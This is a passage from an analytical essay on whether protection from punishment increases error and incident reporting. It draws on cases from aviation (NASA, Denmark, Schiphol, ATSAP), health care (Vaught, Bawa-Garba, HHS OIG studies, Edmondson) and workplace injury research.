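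The waiver can distort the sample. Suppose pilots stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times a year. They report 80 percent of the cases they think the FAA has noticed, because they want the receipt, and 20 percent of the others. If they think the FAA notices 100 cases, NASA receives 80 + 180 = 260 reports. If new radar software leads them to think the FAA notices 400, NASA receives 320 + 120 = 440. Reports rise by more than two-thirds, although pilots still stray 1,000 times a year.

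Reporters don't always describe their own mistakes. At the 1979 hearing, Bond said that observers or other third parties had reported six out of ten incidents involving human error. If that share applied to Winant's 11,000 human-error reports, only about 4,400 came from people directly involved. Reynard later wrote that reporters frankly admitted their own mistakes, but acknowledged that their biases and fears could affect what they wrote.

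## What happened to reporting when protection changed in other systems

NASA's system has always combined confidentiality with a waiver of penalties. Denmark unintentionally came closer to testing confidentiality alone in 1997, when Danish pilots' reports lost their confidentiality but the penalties for errors stayed the same.

### Denmark loses confidentiality, then guarantees it

Danish pilots had been sending occurrence reports to the aviation authority with no legal guarantee against prosecution or release to the press. In 1997 the country's freedom of information act forced the authority to reveal what the reports contained. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors, says that airlines and other operators protested and that accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports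 was half what it had been in 1996.

The loss of confidentiality is the most obvious cause of the fall in reports, because nobody had changed the rules on who should report or what they could be punished for. Publicity may also have made prosecution seem more likely, and some of the fall may have come from airlines holding back reports that pilots were still writing. Christensen gives no counts for those years.

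In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why controllers did not report their errors. Parliament then unanimously changed the law, with effect from August 2001. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an article on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, describes the terms. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report, and can be fined if they don't. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. Breaching a report's confidentiality is an offense. Employers can still retrain a controller whose report reveals a lack of competence, or take the controller off duty.

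Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, covers the system's first two years. Flight reports rose by more than 75 percent compared with the old system. Much of the rise may have been a recovery. If flight reports were still at half their 1996 level when the law changed, a 75 percent increase would have brought them to only 88 percent of the 1996 level. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, about 69 percent of them flight reports. The increase lasted, with the total reaching 20,722 by March 2007, an average of about 3,700 a year.

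According to GAIN, Denmark's air traffic control provider, Naviair, received 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the year after. But the second figure covers more kinds of events. In *Drawing the Line*, a paper on Dutch reporting rules, the psychologist Patrick Hudson cites Naviair's head of incident investigation, who said that controllers had previously reported only losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Reports of these rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, over one year according to GAIN and two according to Hudson. The other 930 or so reports concerned previously unreported events, such as equipment failures and departures from procedure.

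### Duty and immunity

Controllers had never risked punishment for broken radios, so immunity does not explain why they started to report them. The new duty to report and its official list of events probably account for most of these reports. Losses of separation are a better test of immunity because the controller may be at fault, but the duty could have affected those reports too. Pilots now had to report the same events, and a controller whose error appeared in a pilot's report was protected only if the controller had also reported it. Silence therefore became riskier for controllers, as it is for a cartel member whose partner might confess.

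Suppose that before the law, a controller expected to lose 10 days' pay for reporting an error. Staying silent carried a 20 percent chance of losing 20 days' pay, an average loss of 4 days, so the controller said nothing. Immunity alone would remove the penalty for reporting, and the controller would report. But the duty to report could have the same result without immunity. If compulsory reports from pilots raised the chance of discovery to 60 percent, silence would cost an average of 12 days' pay, more than the 10 days lost by reporting.

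Naviair made other changes that could have increased reporting. It wrote to every controller, held briefings, let controllers report from any computer and set up a department with six investigators, who shared their conclusions with whoever had filed the report. The Danish figures after 2001 therefore show the combined effect of protection and these changes. The fall after 1997 is better evidence that protection matters, even though the only figure for it is a rough proportion.

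### The Schiphol prosecution

On December 10, 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was accelerating for takeoff in low visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its crew saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. They stopped in time. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* describes how a trainee controller came to clear the takeoff. An assistant, who had no ground radar display, passed on where she thought the tow was. The trainee saw it on radar at the edge of the runway and thought it had finished crossing. The labels on a new panel of buttons for the runway's stop lights were ambiguous, and the trainee's coach was also supervising the tower. The air traffic control agency's investigators made 23 recommendations, all about the system.

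About two years after the incident, a prosecutor charged the trainee, the coach and the assistant with providing air traffic control in a dangerous manner. In August 2001 a judge fined the trainee and the coach about $450 each and acquitted the assistant. In 2002 a higher court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment.

SKYbrary reports that incident reports from controllers fell by 50 percent during the proceedings, but does not give a source. Julian Moxon, a *Flight International* journalist, attributes the figure to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization. Another article in the magazine attributes it to the Dutch air traffic control agency. These accounts probably repeat a single figure from the controllers' employer, which had an interest in discouraging further prosecutions. None gives the number of reports before and after the drop.

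The best check is a graph in Hans Houtman's 2009 master's thesis, *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*. Houtman had spent some 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before moving to the air traffic control agency. His graph of incident reports from 1999 to 2008 shows a dip in 2001 for both severe and less severe incidents, which he attributes to the sentencing. But the first sentences came in August, so fear of prosecution must have begun earlier if it explains a low total for the whole year. A dip in 2001 also suggests that reporting recovered fairly soon, even though the higher court convicted all three controllers the following year. The agency's head, Eric Kroese, was gloomier after that ruling, telling Moxon's magazine, "We are still suffering because of it."

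Houtman also asked about reporting at two Dutch airlines that had been through judicial investigations after accidents, one of which led to a prosecution. Neither airline had seen a drop in reports that it could connect with the legal proceedings, but one had run a campaign to encourage reporting and acknowledged that this might have hidden an effect. Houtman's untested suggestion is that news of a prosecution may affect controllers more because they work alongside many colleagues during a shift, while pilots usually work with one.

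There is little evidence from the rest of Europe that the effect was general. In 2004 a Eurocontrol safety official told *Flight International* that reporting had not fallen across Europe as it had in the Netherlands, although Eurocontrol's central reporting system was still new. Italian courts had just given long prison sentences to a controller and three administrators over a runway collision in Milan. David Learmount later quoted a Eurocontrol manager in the same magazine as saying that reports of runway incursions had much improved, although the threat of prosecution remained.

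Dutch prosecutors now generally have no access to reports made under the European regulation, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Decision* (2023). The office that analyzes the reports refers a case to them only if it suspects intent or gross negligence. Reporting became compulsory in 2007, according to the Dutch inspectorate IVW, so any estimate of how such limits affected the number of reports would also have to account for that change.

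### American controllers and airline pilots

In July 2008, the FAA opened its Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP) to American controllers, who could already report to NASA with some protection from discipline. The FAA, which both employs the controllers and regulates aviation, agreed the terms with their union. A committee of three, representing management, the union and the FAA's safety oversight staff, must agree on whether to accept each report. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA cannot discipline the controller, except for gross negligence or illegal activity.

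NASA receives copies of ATSAP reports, so their number can be compared with the number controllers send to NASA directly. According to *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012), direct reports peaked at 1,689 in 2006, and ATSAP supplied 8,474 in 2010, five times as many. Some controllers switched programs, and only 56 reports came directly to NASA in 2011. But even if every report in the peak year had moved to ATSAP, that would account for only a fifth of the 2010 total.

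Many of these reports concerned events that the FAA had not otherwise recorded, as the argument about fear predicts. Guzzetti, an assistant inspector general at the Department of Transportation, told Congress in *The State of Aviation Safety and FAA's Oversight* (2012) that 5,279 of 8,473 reports of potential safety events in fiscal year 2011 were "unknown" in this sense. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012) examined a sample of 70 of these, found four in which the controller had already talked to a supervisor about the event, and estimated that local managers knew about roughly 6 percent of the unknown events, with a wide margin of error.

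The committees do not check reports of unknown events with the facility where they happened, because this could expose the controller. The FAA therefore learned about thousands of possible errors but could not confirm them. The auditors also worried that staff would see the program as an amnesty. One committee had accepted a report about a controller watching a video player on duty. Another had refused to order more training for a trainee responsible for a serious loss of separation eight days after qualifying for the position. The controllers' union, NATCA, replied in *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety* that much of the information might have stayed unknown without the program.

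The FAA also credited better reporting, including through ATSAP, for most of the rise in officially recorded controller errors from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in 2010. Guzzetti found no evidence that the program was the main cause, partly because the official count left out many of the errors that controllers reported through it. At one facility in Southern California, regulators had withdrawn permission for aircraft to land closer together than normal, which accounted for nearly a quarter of the increase. Another 136 of the 653 additional errors came from long-distance control centers, where computers had been detecting such errors for years, so Guzzetti thought at least some of that rise was real. Together these account for nearly half of the increase, and new software for detecting errors near airports may explain some of the rest.

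ATSAP resembles an older program for airline employees, the Aviation Safety Action Program. American Airlines and Delta both left that program for a time in disputes over punishing pilots who had reported their own errors, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. Such gaps could be a good test of whether protection affects reporting, because if it does, reports should fall when a program lapses and recover when it resumes. But the airlines do not seem to have published counts from before, during and after the gaps.

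### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, could not find a prescribed sedative in an automated drug cabinet. She overrode the cabinet's controls, which her lawyer said was common at the time, and took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyzes the muscles. The patient, 75-year-old Charlene Murphey, died. Vaught promptly reported the error, as the hospital required, and the hospital fired her eight days later, according to *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, an interview-based study of nurses' reactions to the case. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and of abuse or neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years' probation.

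Nurses could draw opposite lessons from Vaught's case. She reported the error and lost her job. But according to Healthcare Innovation's *Patient Safety Leaders Respond to Prosecution of Medication Error*, the investigation that preceded the charges began with an anonymous tip to the federal agency that runs Medicare, so keeping quiet might not have protected her either.

Three days after the verdict, the American Hospital Association's *Statement in Response to the Conviction of Nurse RaDonda Vaught* (Begley, 2022) predicted that the conviction would have a "chilling effect" and discourage staff from admitting mistakes. In June, a critical care doctor in San Diego told Fortune (2022) that a sizeable percentage of nurses had changed how they practiced to protect themselves. This was one doctor's impression, and it was not specifically about reporting.

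The few available figures instead show an increase in reporting. A year after the verdict, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic said that their staff were reporting more errors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?* One explanation was that COVID-19 had declined and staff had more time to fill in reports. The extra time could have masked a drop caused by fear. For example, if it would have raised reports by 30 percent and fear cut them by 10 percent, reports would still have risen by 17 percent. Two hospital systems also cannot represent the whole country, and those where reporting had fallen might have been less willing to say so.

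### The case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba

Six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in England in 2011. In November 2015 a jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee doctor, and Isabel Amaro, a nurse, of gross negligence manslaughter. The hospital's own investigation had found 17 contributory factors and no single cause, according to O&G Magazine, a medical publication from Australia and New Zealand. A tribunal suspended Bawa-Garba but let her remain a doctor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, challenged this decision in the High Court and won in January 2018. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in August.

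Doctors feared that what they wrote about their mistakes might be used against them. British doctors write reflections on their cases for training and appraisal. Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, says Bawa-Garba's reflections had informed the experts who testified at her trial. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, says her reflective diary was not part of the evidence. One general practitioner told Pulse he had become "much more vague" in his appraisal notes so that nobody could trace them to a particular case.

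His answer suggests that fear can make written accounts less useful, as O'Leary and Chappell had warned about aviation reports. But it concerns one doctor's appraisal notes and doesn't show whether doctors reported fewer incidents. According to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley, researchers compared doctors' views before, during and after the months between the two rulings. Doctors felt more negative about their regulator during those months, but the researchers found no change in doctors' professional behavior.

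*How often do doctors report serious clinical incidents?* counted doctors' reports of incidents that caused at least moderate harm at two NHS hospitals, using records from 2011 to 2019. Doctors reported very few throughout, with no significant change in their behavior. The researchers were not looking for an effect of the Bawa-Garba case, and one of the hospitals had kept no data from before 2017. The low numbers would also have made a fall hard to detect. At one hospital, doctors below consultant rank had reported only two deaths in six years.

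### How far the cases support a causal claim

The best evidence comes from cases where people lost protection. When reports in Denmark lost confidentiality in 1997, their number fell by half, although nobody was campaigning to discourage reporting. Controllers' reports in the Netherlands fell around the time of the prosecution, and pilots' reports of near collisions in the United States fell after the FAA ended its immunity in 1971. Fear or distrust probably contributed to at least some of these declines.

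People who write about blame are more likely to hear of prosecutions that reduced reporting than of those that made no difference. The Schiphol case became famous across Europe, while the two Dutch airlines with no visible drop in reporting appear in a master's thesis. The average effect of a prosecution may therefore be smaller than the Schiphol case suggests.

The cases also differ in how many people had reason to feel less safe. The Danish disclosure potentially affected every pilot who sent a report. The Schiphol defendants belonged to a small profession and had the same employer as the other controllers whose reports fell. A nurse in Ohio who read about Vaught had no direct evidence that her own hospital would treat her differently. This might explain why reports did not fall at the two American hospital systems, but it is an explanation after the fact. Researchers could test it by comparing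 error reports from before and after the verdict at hospitals in Tennessee and elsewhere.

The aviation cases make it likely that people report fewer errors when they lose protection, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many fewer. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the effect of confidentiality than for that of immunity, because reports in Denmark fell after a loss of confidentiality alone. The health care cases show that prosecutions frighten staff, but not that staff report less as a result.

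A program that starts at different places on different dates would allow a stronger test. ATSAP took more than two years to reach every facility, so some controllers had its protection before others. Computers at the long-distance centers were already detecting losses of separation, so researchers could compare the share of these events that controllers reported at centers with ATSAP and at centers still waiting for it. American railroads offer a similar opportunity because they first tried confidential close-call reporting at a few sites.

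## How much of the silence is due to fear

Protecting staff from punishment can only add the reports that they withhold out of fear. In the inequality from the first section, fear raises the expected penalty for reporting, a lack of time raises the effort, and the belief that nothing will change lowers the benefit. A nurse who doesn't recognize an event as reportable never weighs any of these. If that is the usual reason for silence, hospitals need clearer definitions of what to report more than they need to offer immunity.

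### The harm that American hospitals miss

The inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has counted harm to hospital patients without relying on reports. Its reviewers examine the medical records of a random sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. They list the harm that medical care caused, then ask each hospital whether its systems had detected it.

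*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) covers 302 harmful events that reviewers found among 780 patients who left the hospital in October 2008. Hospitals answered questions about 293 of these events, and staff had reported 40 of those, or 14 percent. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

Hospital administrators thought that staff had probably not considered 62 percent of the events reportable. These included expected side effects, harm without an obvious error, and harm that was minor or soon put right. Another 25 percent were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed that a colleague would report them.

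If the administrators were right, fear could have suppressed at most that 25 percent. Even if staff had reported all of these events, hospitals would have captured only 38 percent of the harm. But the administrators were guessing at other people's reasons about two years later, and a nurse who kept quiet for fear of management probably wouldn't have told management why. A frightened nurse also has a motive to regard a hemorrhage as an expected complication.

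The latest figures, published in July 2025 in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, cover patients who left the hospital in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 events they answered questions about, or 35 percent. They had missed an estimated 49 percent, and the inspectors could not tell what had happened with the other 16 percent.

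The share of events missed fell from 86 percent to 49 percent, but the earlier figure covered only incident reporting systems, while the later one covered any kind of monitoring. The drop therefore does not show that staff have become more willing to report. Reviews of medical records flagged 54 percent of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40 percent, and neither method depends on someone admitting a mistake.

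TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* gives the hospitals' reasons for missing events:

| Reason the hospital gave | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event to be harm | 46% |
| Staff could not distinguish it from the patient's illness | 20% |
| Recording such events was not standard practice | 16% |
| The hospital's systems should have captured it | 8% |
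| The event occurred after the patient went home | 4% |

*Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that some hospitals required reports only for harm that led to serious injury or death. Fear is again not among the reasons listed, and the hospitals were again answering on behalf of their staff, this time about five years after the events.

These figures are also a poor test of how much fear suppresses reporting, because much of the harm did not involve a mistake. The inspectors judged that better care could have prevented only 43 percent of the events in the 2018 sample. A nurse whose patient reacts badly to a correctly given drug has little to hide. The sample also includes only patients who came to harm, so it contains no near misses, which fearful staff should find easiest to leave unreported.

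Failing to recognize an event can be convenient. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) looked at the 94 events that hospitals had captured. Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them to outside bodies, and they reported 5. One hospital did not report an intestinal infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the inspectors' doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission. The inspectors attributed such omissions partly to confusion over the rules, which in this case spared the hospital from reporting an infection caught there.

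Confusion is a weaker explanation when the harm is obvious. A September 2025 report listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page found that nursing homes failed to report 43 percent of the falls that seriously injured residents and put them in the hospital. Such falls are hard to mistake for normal care, so the homes may have feared the consequences or been careless with paperwork.

### Fear or futility

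Mark Graban, a management consultant whose book about fear and futility is due out in 2027, argues in Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) that the 2025 findings point to futility more than fear. Among 48 captured events for which the inspectors had enough information, hospitals investigated 17 and made changes after 11. Hospitals in the 2012 study had investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy after 5. A nurse who saw so few changes might well stop reporting events. But the hospitals did not say that staff had given up, so the findings don't directly show futility any more than they show fear.

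More than 760,000 staff of England's National Health Service answered its survey in autumn 2025, according to the NHS Staff Survey's *National Results*. The charity Patient Safety Learning reports that 71 percent felt secure raising concerns about unsafe care, but only 55 percent were confident that their organization would act on them. At least 15 percent must therefore have felt secure without being confident of any action, and promising them protection would do little to encourage them to speak up. About 39 percent did not agree that they got feedback about changes made after errors and incidents. The problem may be growing, since Nuffield Trust's *Generational divides stark as NHS Staff Survey shows worrying signs* (2026) reports that confidence that organizations act on concerns has fallen.

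People who feel secure raising a concern may not feel secure admitting a mistake. A nurse might complain about a faulty pump but hide a wrong dose, for example. In the survey, 41 percent of respondents could not say with confidence that their organization treats people fairly when they are involved in errors, near misses or incidents. Fear of unfair treatment therefore seems about as common as doubt that anything will change.

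American hospital staff complain more about workload than about how their hospital responds to mistakes. In a 2024 survey of 284,036 people at 445 hospitals, 64 percent gave favorable answers about the response to mistakes, but only 55 percent said they had enough staff for the work, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. AHRQ, the federal agency that collects the answers, warns in its *SOPS Hospital Database* that hospitals volunteer their data and do not represent the whole country. The scores also show how common each complaint is, but not how many reports it prevents.

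A comparison across industries complicates the case against punishment. The safety organization ECRI and the Just Culture Company, which David Marx founded, gathered data on how 12 industries respond to workers' errors. Their announcement, published by The ICE Community, ranks aviation with policing and ambulance services as the most punitive, and health care among the least. If an employer's punitiveness alone determined how much people report, aviation should have some of the weakest reporting, yet other industries copy its approach to reporting. One possible reason is that pilots can report to NASA without going through their employer. The comparison warrants some caution because the Just Culture Company has a commercial interest in showing that workplaces are punitive.

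### Better-led nursing units with more recorded errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson set out to test whether better-led hospital teams make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reviewing charts and visiting the units every day and by collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that hurt patients or could have. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient-days. Separately, 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists received a questionnaire asking them to rate their unit and its nurse manager, and 159 responded.

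Contrary to what Edmondson expected, units whose members thought better of their manager had more recorded errors. She ranked the units on each measure and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the order is identical. The correlation with the error rate was 0.74 for the manager's coaching and 0.76 for the unit's perceived performance. With eight units, moving one unit four places in an otherwise identical ranking gives a correlation of 0.76.

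Edmondson thought that members of the better-led units were more willing to reveal their errors. She found support for this when she separated the errors by how they were discovered. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for those that investigators also found in the charts. If the better-led units had made more errors, the charts should have shown the same pattern. Unpreventable drug reactions were unrelated to leadership, which counts against the idea that the better-led units just had sicker patients.

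A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the questionnaires, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except that one unit was clearly out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that managers of the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those in the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

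Edmondson later developed the idea as *psychological safety*, a team's shared belief that speaking up will not be held against the speaker. She found that it varied between wards of the same hospital, depending on particular doctors and nurse managers. A hospital-wide promise not to punish may therefore make little difference on a ward where the manager humiliates people. *A study of error reporting by nurses* (Munn, Lynn and Knafl, 2023), based on a survey of more than 650 nurses and nurse managers, also stressed the importance of psychological safety and inclusive leaders.

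Edmondson acknowledged that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed, and her sample of eight units was very small. The study is also weaker evidence about fear than people often assume, because the question closest to fear was whether mistakes were held against the person who made them. Units that answered more favorably tended to have more recorded errors, but the correlation was only 0.44 and not significant. A good manager may also explain what to report and fix the problems that reports reveal, so some of the difference between units could come from staff knowing what to report and seeing that reports are useful. *The Barriers and Enhancers to Trust in a Just Culture* (2022), a review of hospital research, likewise lists both knowledge of the reporting system and fear of shame, and found that this fear was greater among less experienced staff.

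### Injuries at work

An injured worker usually knows that something has happened, so unnoticed events should account for less underreporting in industry than in hospitals. In 2008, the psychologist Tahira Probst and two colleagues compared recorded with actual injuries at a large construction site in the northwestern United States. All 38 contractors there belonged to one insurance program, so its medical claims showed how many workers had been hurt. The companies' official logs contained about 3 injuries per 100 workers a year and omitted another 11 per 100 that should have been recorded.

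Probst's team also asked 1,390 employees how seriously their companies took safety. Companies with poor scores had left out 81 percent of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47 percent at companies with good scores. Each of these injuries had led to an insurance claim, so the workers had not hidden them completely. Employers had their own reasons to want few injuries on record, and they may have been responsible for much of the silence.

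In 2010 Probst and Armando Estrada asked 425 workers in five hazardous industries about accidents they had not reported to their employers. The workers had left about two and a half accidents unreported for every one they reported. They left more unreported where the employer took safety less seriously and where supervisors enforced safety rules inconsistently. Firm enforcement does not necessarily silence people, which fits Wachter and Pronovost's argument about hand washing.

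In 1999, Glenn Pransky and colleagues surveyed 98 workers at three industrial plants and asked why injuries went unreported. Fewer than 5 percent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, although more than 85 percent had work-related symptoms and 30 percent had lost work time or needed lighter duties. Some feared reprisals, while others thought pain was a normal part of the job or of getting older, had seen managers ignore earlier reports, or did not want to lose their usual work.

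Some employers pay bonuses for periods without a recorded injury. Suppose 20 workers will each get $500 if nobody reports an injury this month, and one of them sprains a wrist on the last day. Reporting it would cost every worker $500, so the injured worker has a financial reason to stay silent and the other 19 have a reason to object to a report, even though the employer has not threatened anyone. The bonus may also encourage people to work more carefully, and we can't tell from a drop in recorded injuries which effect was larger.

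There is little direct evidence on these bonuses. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that a quarter of American manufacturers had safety incentive programs. It found only two studies that had tested whether such programs affect reporting, and neither found a relationship. But several experts it consulted believed that bonuses tied to injury rates discourage reports.

A 2016 regulation from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) forbids employers to dismiss or otherwise discriminate against workers for reporting an injury. Employers may still discipline an injured worker for breaking a safety rule, even if the worker's own report revealed the violation, provided they treat uninjured rule-breakers the same way. OSHA clarified in 2018 that employers may also pay bonuses for injury-free periods if they take steps to keep workers willing to report, such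 as rewarding those who point out hazards.

### Confessions that close the case

Studies that count reports can miss another effect of punishment. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, followed an unnamed organization for two years as it replaced a punitive system. The organization had 1,400 employees, 400 of whom directly operated a safety-critical process. Laursen is an air traffic controller who had run incident investigations.

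Under the old system, operators reported incidents to their line managers, who reminded them to be careful, gave them extra coaching or sent them for retraining. According to one memo, a trainee had lost his job and might face further sanctions. The number of incidents did not fall, and different operators kept repeating the same ones.

About six months into the study, the organization set up a safety staff made up of operators. Anyone involved in an incident could report directly to them, in writing or in person, and nobody else could connect that person with the event. Dekker and Laursen interviewed operators and others before and after the change, and compared incident reports from the two periods.

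The researchers wanted to find out whether people report more mainly because they no longer face punishment, or whether other factors matter too. Operators had been quick to confess even under the old system. Colleagues who worked with the same process would have noticed and reported most incidents, and anyone who had stayed silent would have faced worse consequences. Owning up was "almost seen as an act of honor". But operators disclosed as little as possible when they confessed. The operator admitted an error, the manager issued a reprimand, and both could regard the matter as closed. The manager did not have to investigate working conditions, and the operator avoided harder questions and perhaps the attention of the regulator.

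One operator admitted, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place". The operator had built a version more favorable to the front-line staff, which the line manager had encouraged. The manager had also wrongly assumed that the incident had a single cause, which made this version easier to build.

The inequality can explain these confessions if people apply it to each fact separately. Suppose an operator has skipped a check because the shift was short-staffed and everybody skips it. If there is a 90 percent chance that colleagues will reveal the incident, and the penalty for concealment is 20 days' pay, silence about the incident costs an average of 18 days' pay. Confessing to a moment's inattention costs 2 days' pay, so the operator confesses. But if there is only a 5 percent chance that anyone will discover the habit of skipping the check, hiding it costs an average of 1 day's pay, while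 admitting it would add, say, 5 days' pay to the penalty. The operator doesn't mention the habit, and the organization learns about the incident but not its cause.

After the change, operators sent in more reports, and the reports were more relevant and detailed. Investigators who used to write that an operator should have paid more attention now asked why the operator's actions had made sense at the time, and typically found more contributing causes. Operators particularly valued talking to colleagues who understood the work. One said that under the old system "you were placed in the hot seat", but that the safety staff had never made any accusation.

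The operators said they reported more chiefly because they realized they could "make a difference", not because punishment had stopped. This is the best evidence here that believing reports are futile can matter more than fear, though it comes from interviews. Dekker and Laursen worked closely with the new safety staff, and operators may have preferred to say they felt useful rather than relieved. The organization also removed the punishment and made reports more useful at the same time, so operators might not have cared about making a difference if they could still have lost their jobs for giving a full account.

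Dekker and Laursen do not say how many reports the organization received before or after the change, but their account of the old confessions does not depend on those numbers. It shows that punishment can distort what people report as well as reduce how much they report. A safety office that counted the confessions would have seen a high reporting rate. If it had also counted the stated causes, it would have found inattention cited often, and management would have had more reason to keep reprimanding people.

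This limits what an organization can achieve with Kaplow and Shavell's smaller penalty for people who report. Their scheme works well for a regulator that mainly needs to know that a company dumped waste. A hospital also needs to know why a nurse skipped a check, and often only the nurse can explain. A smaller penalty may persuade the nurse to report but still give them a reason to leave out the explanation.

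## Whether just-culture reforms made organizations safer

More reports are only useful if they lead to fewer accidents, and the number of reports can't show whether they do.

An early case from American aviation shows that report counts can mislead as a measure of safety. *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), a report for Congress, describes how the FAA, after the 1981 controllers' strike, cited falling numbers of near-collision reports as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before. The Aviation Consumer Action Project doubted this and used the Freedom of Information Act to get the original field reports. It checked three of the FAA's nine regions and found many reports missing from the agency's database. The FAA later raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984, and acknowledged that the numbers had been rising since the strike.

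Pilots had sent in the missing reports, but the FAA had lost track of them. Staff logged a report only after an inspector had investigated it, and some reports were never investigated or never reached headquarters. The original counts therefore left out 40 percent of the reports for 1983 and 49 percent of those for 1984. An official count depends on how many events occur, what share of them people report, and what share of those reports somebody records.

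Even the corrected counts don't show how dangerous flying had become, because pilots decided for themselves what counted as a near collision and air traffic was growing. Reports rose again in 1985, but there were 24 midair collisions that year, the second-lowest total in 20 years.

People who say that a just culture "works" may mean that staff feel safer admitting errors, that they send in more reports, that the organization changes something in response, or that fewer people get hurt. Each of these can happen without the next. Nurses may trust their manager and report every mix-up between two models of morphine pump, but patients are no safer until the hospital replaces the pumps.

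### American hospitals that adopted a just culture

Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, compared American hospitals that said they had adopted a just culture with those that had not. Lean Blog's *Are Hospitals Not Getting Any Closer to Having “Just Cultures”?* (2018) reports that the survey went to 457 hospitals and 270 replied. Of those, 211 had adopted a just culture, according to Physician's Weekly (2018).

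Adopting a just culture had no association with the government's quality ratings, and Edwards found no more correlations between adoption and public measures of safety than chance would produce. Adoption also did not seem to make staff more forthcoming. Self-reports were among the top three sources of cases for review at only 25 hospitals, and these were no more likely than the others to have adopted a just culture.

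Attitudes had hardly changed either. In AHRQ's national staff survey, just over half of respondents still felt that their hospital held mistakes against them, and ratings of how hospitals responded to errors had improved only modestly since 2007. Managers gave ratings about 20 percent higher than their staff did. (AHRQ has since revised the questionnaire, so the 64 percent favorable score from 2024 is not directly comparable.)

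Edwards relied on hospitals to say whether they had adopted a just culture, and adoption could mean anything from a new disciplinary policy to a training video. Only 59 hospitals had not adopted one, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. Hospitals with poor safety records may also have been more likely to adopt one, which would hide an improvement. The results give reason to doubt that announcing a just culture does much, but they don't show what happens when managers stop punishing honest errors.

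Managers at some veterans' hospitals apparently kept punishing staff for errors. *Establishing a Just Culture* is based on focus groups with 16 people leading safety reforms at these hospitals. Several said that executives endorsed a just culture while middle managers undermined it. One said of these managers, "As soon as someone makes an error, they go straight to suspend them". Others complained that managers who did this faced no consequences. The researchers had invited 37 people, and the 16 who came may have been unusually frustrated. But their account fits Edmondson's finding that fear varies from ward to ward within the same hospital.

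### Reports and deaths in English hospitals

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) compared the reporting rate per 100 admissions in 2011 at each of 148 NHS hospital trusts with the trust's mortality ratio. This ratio is the number of patients who died divided by the number expected to die given their age and illnesses. The correlation was −0.01, or practically zero.

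Reporting may still be useful despite this result. If some hospitals report a lot because they are candid and others because they make many errors, the two effects can cancel out. The mortality ratio is also a crude measure of safety, because it is only weakly related to the share of deaths that better care could have avoided. Howell and colleagues concluded that regulators should not judge hospitals by their reporting rates. They cited an earlier review of patients' records that found the national reporting system had picked up only about 5 percent of harmful errors.

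They also compared reporting rates with what staff said about their trusts in the NHS survey:

| What staff said about their trust | Correlation with reporting rate |
|---|---|
| It encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| It tells staff about incidents | 0.23 |
| It gives feedback on changes made | 0.20 |
| It keeps reports confidential | 0.17 |
| It treats staff involved in incidents fairly | 0.07 (not significant) |
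| It punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |
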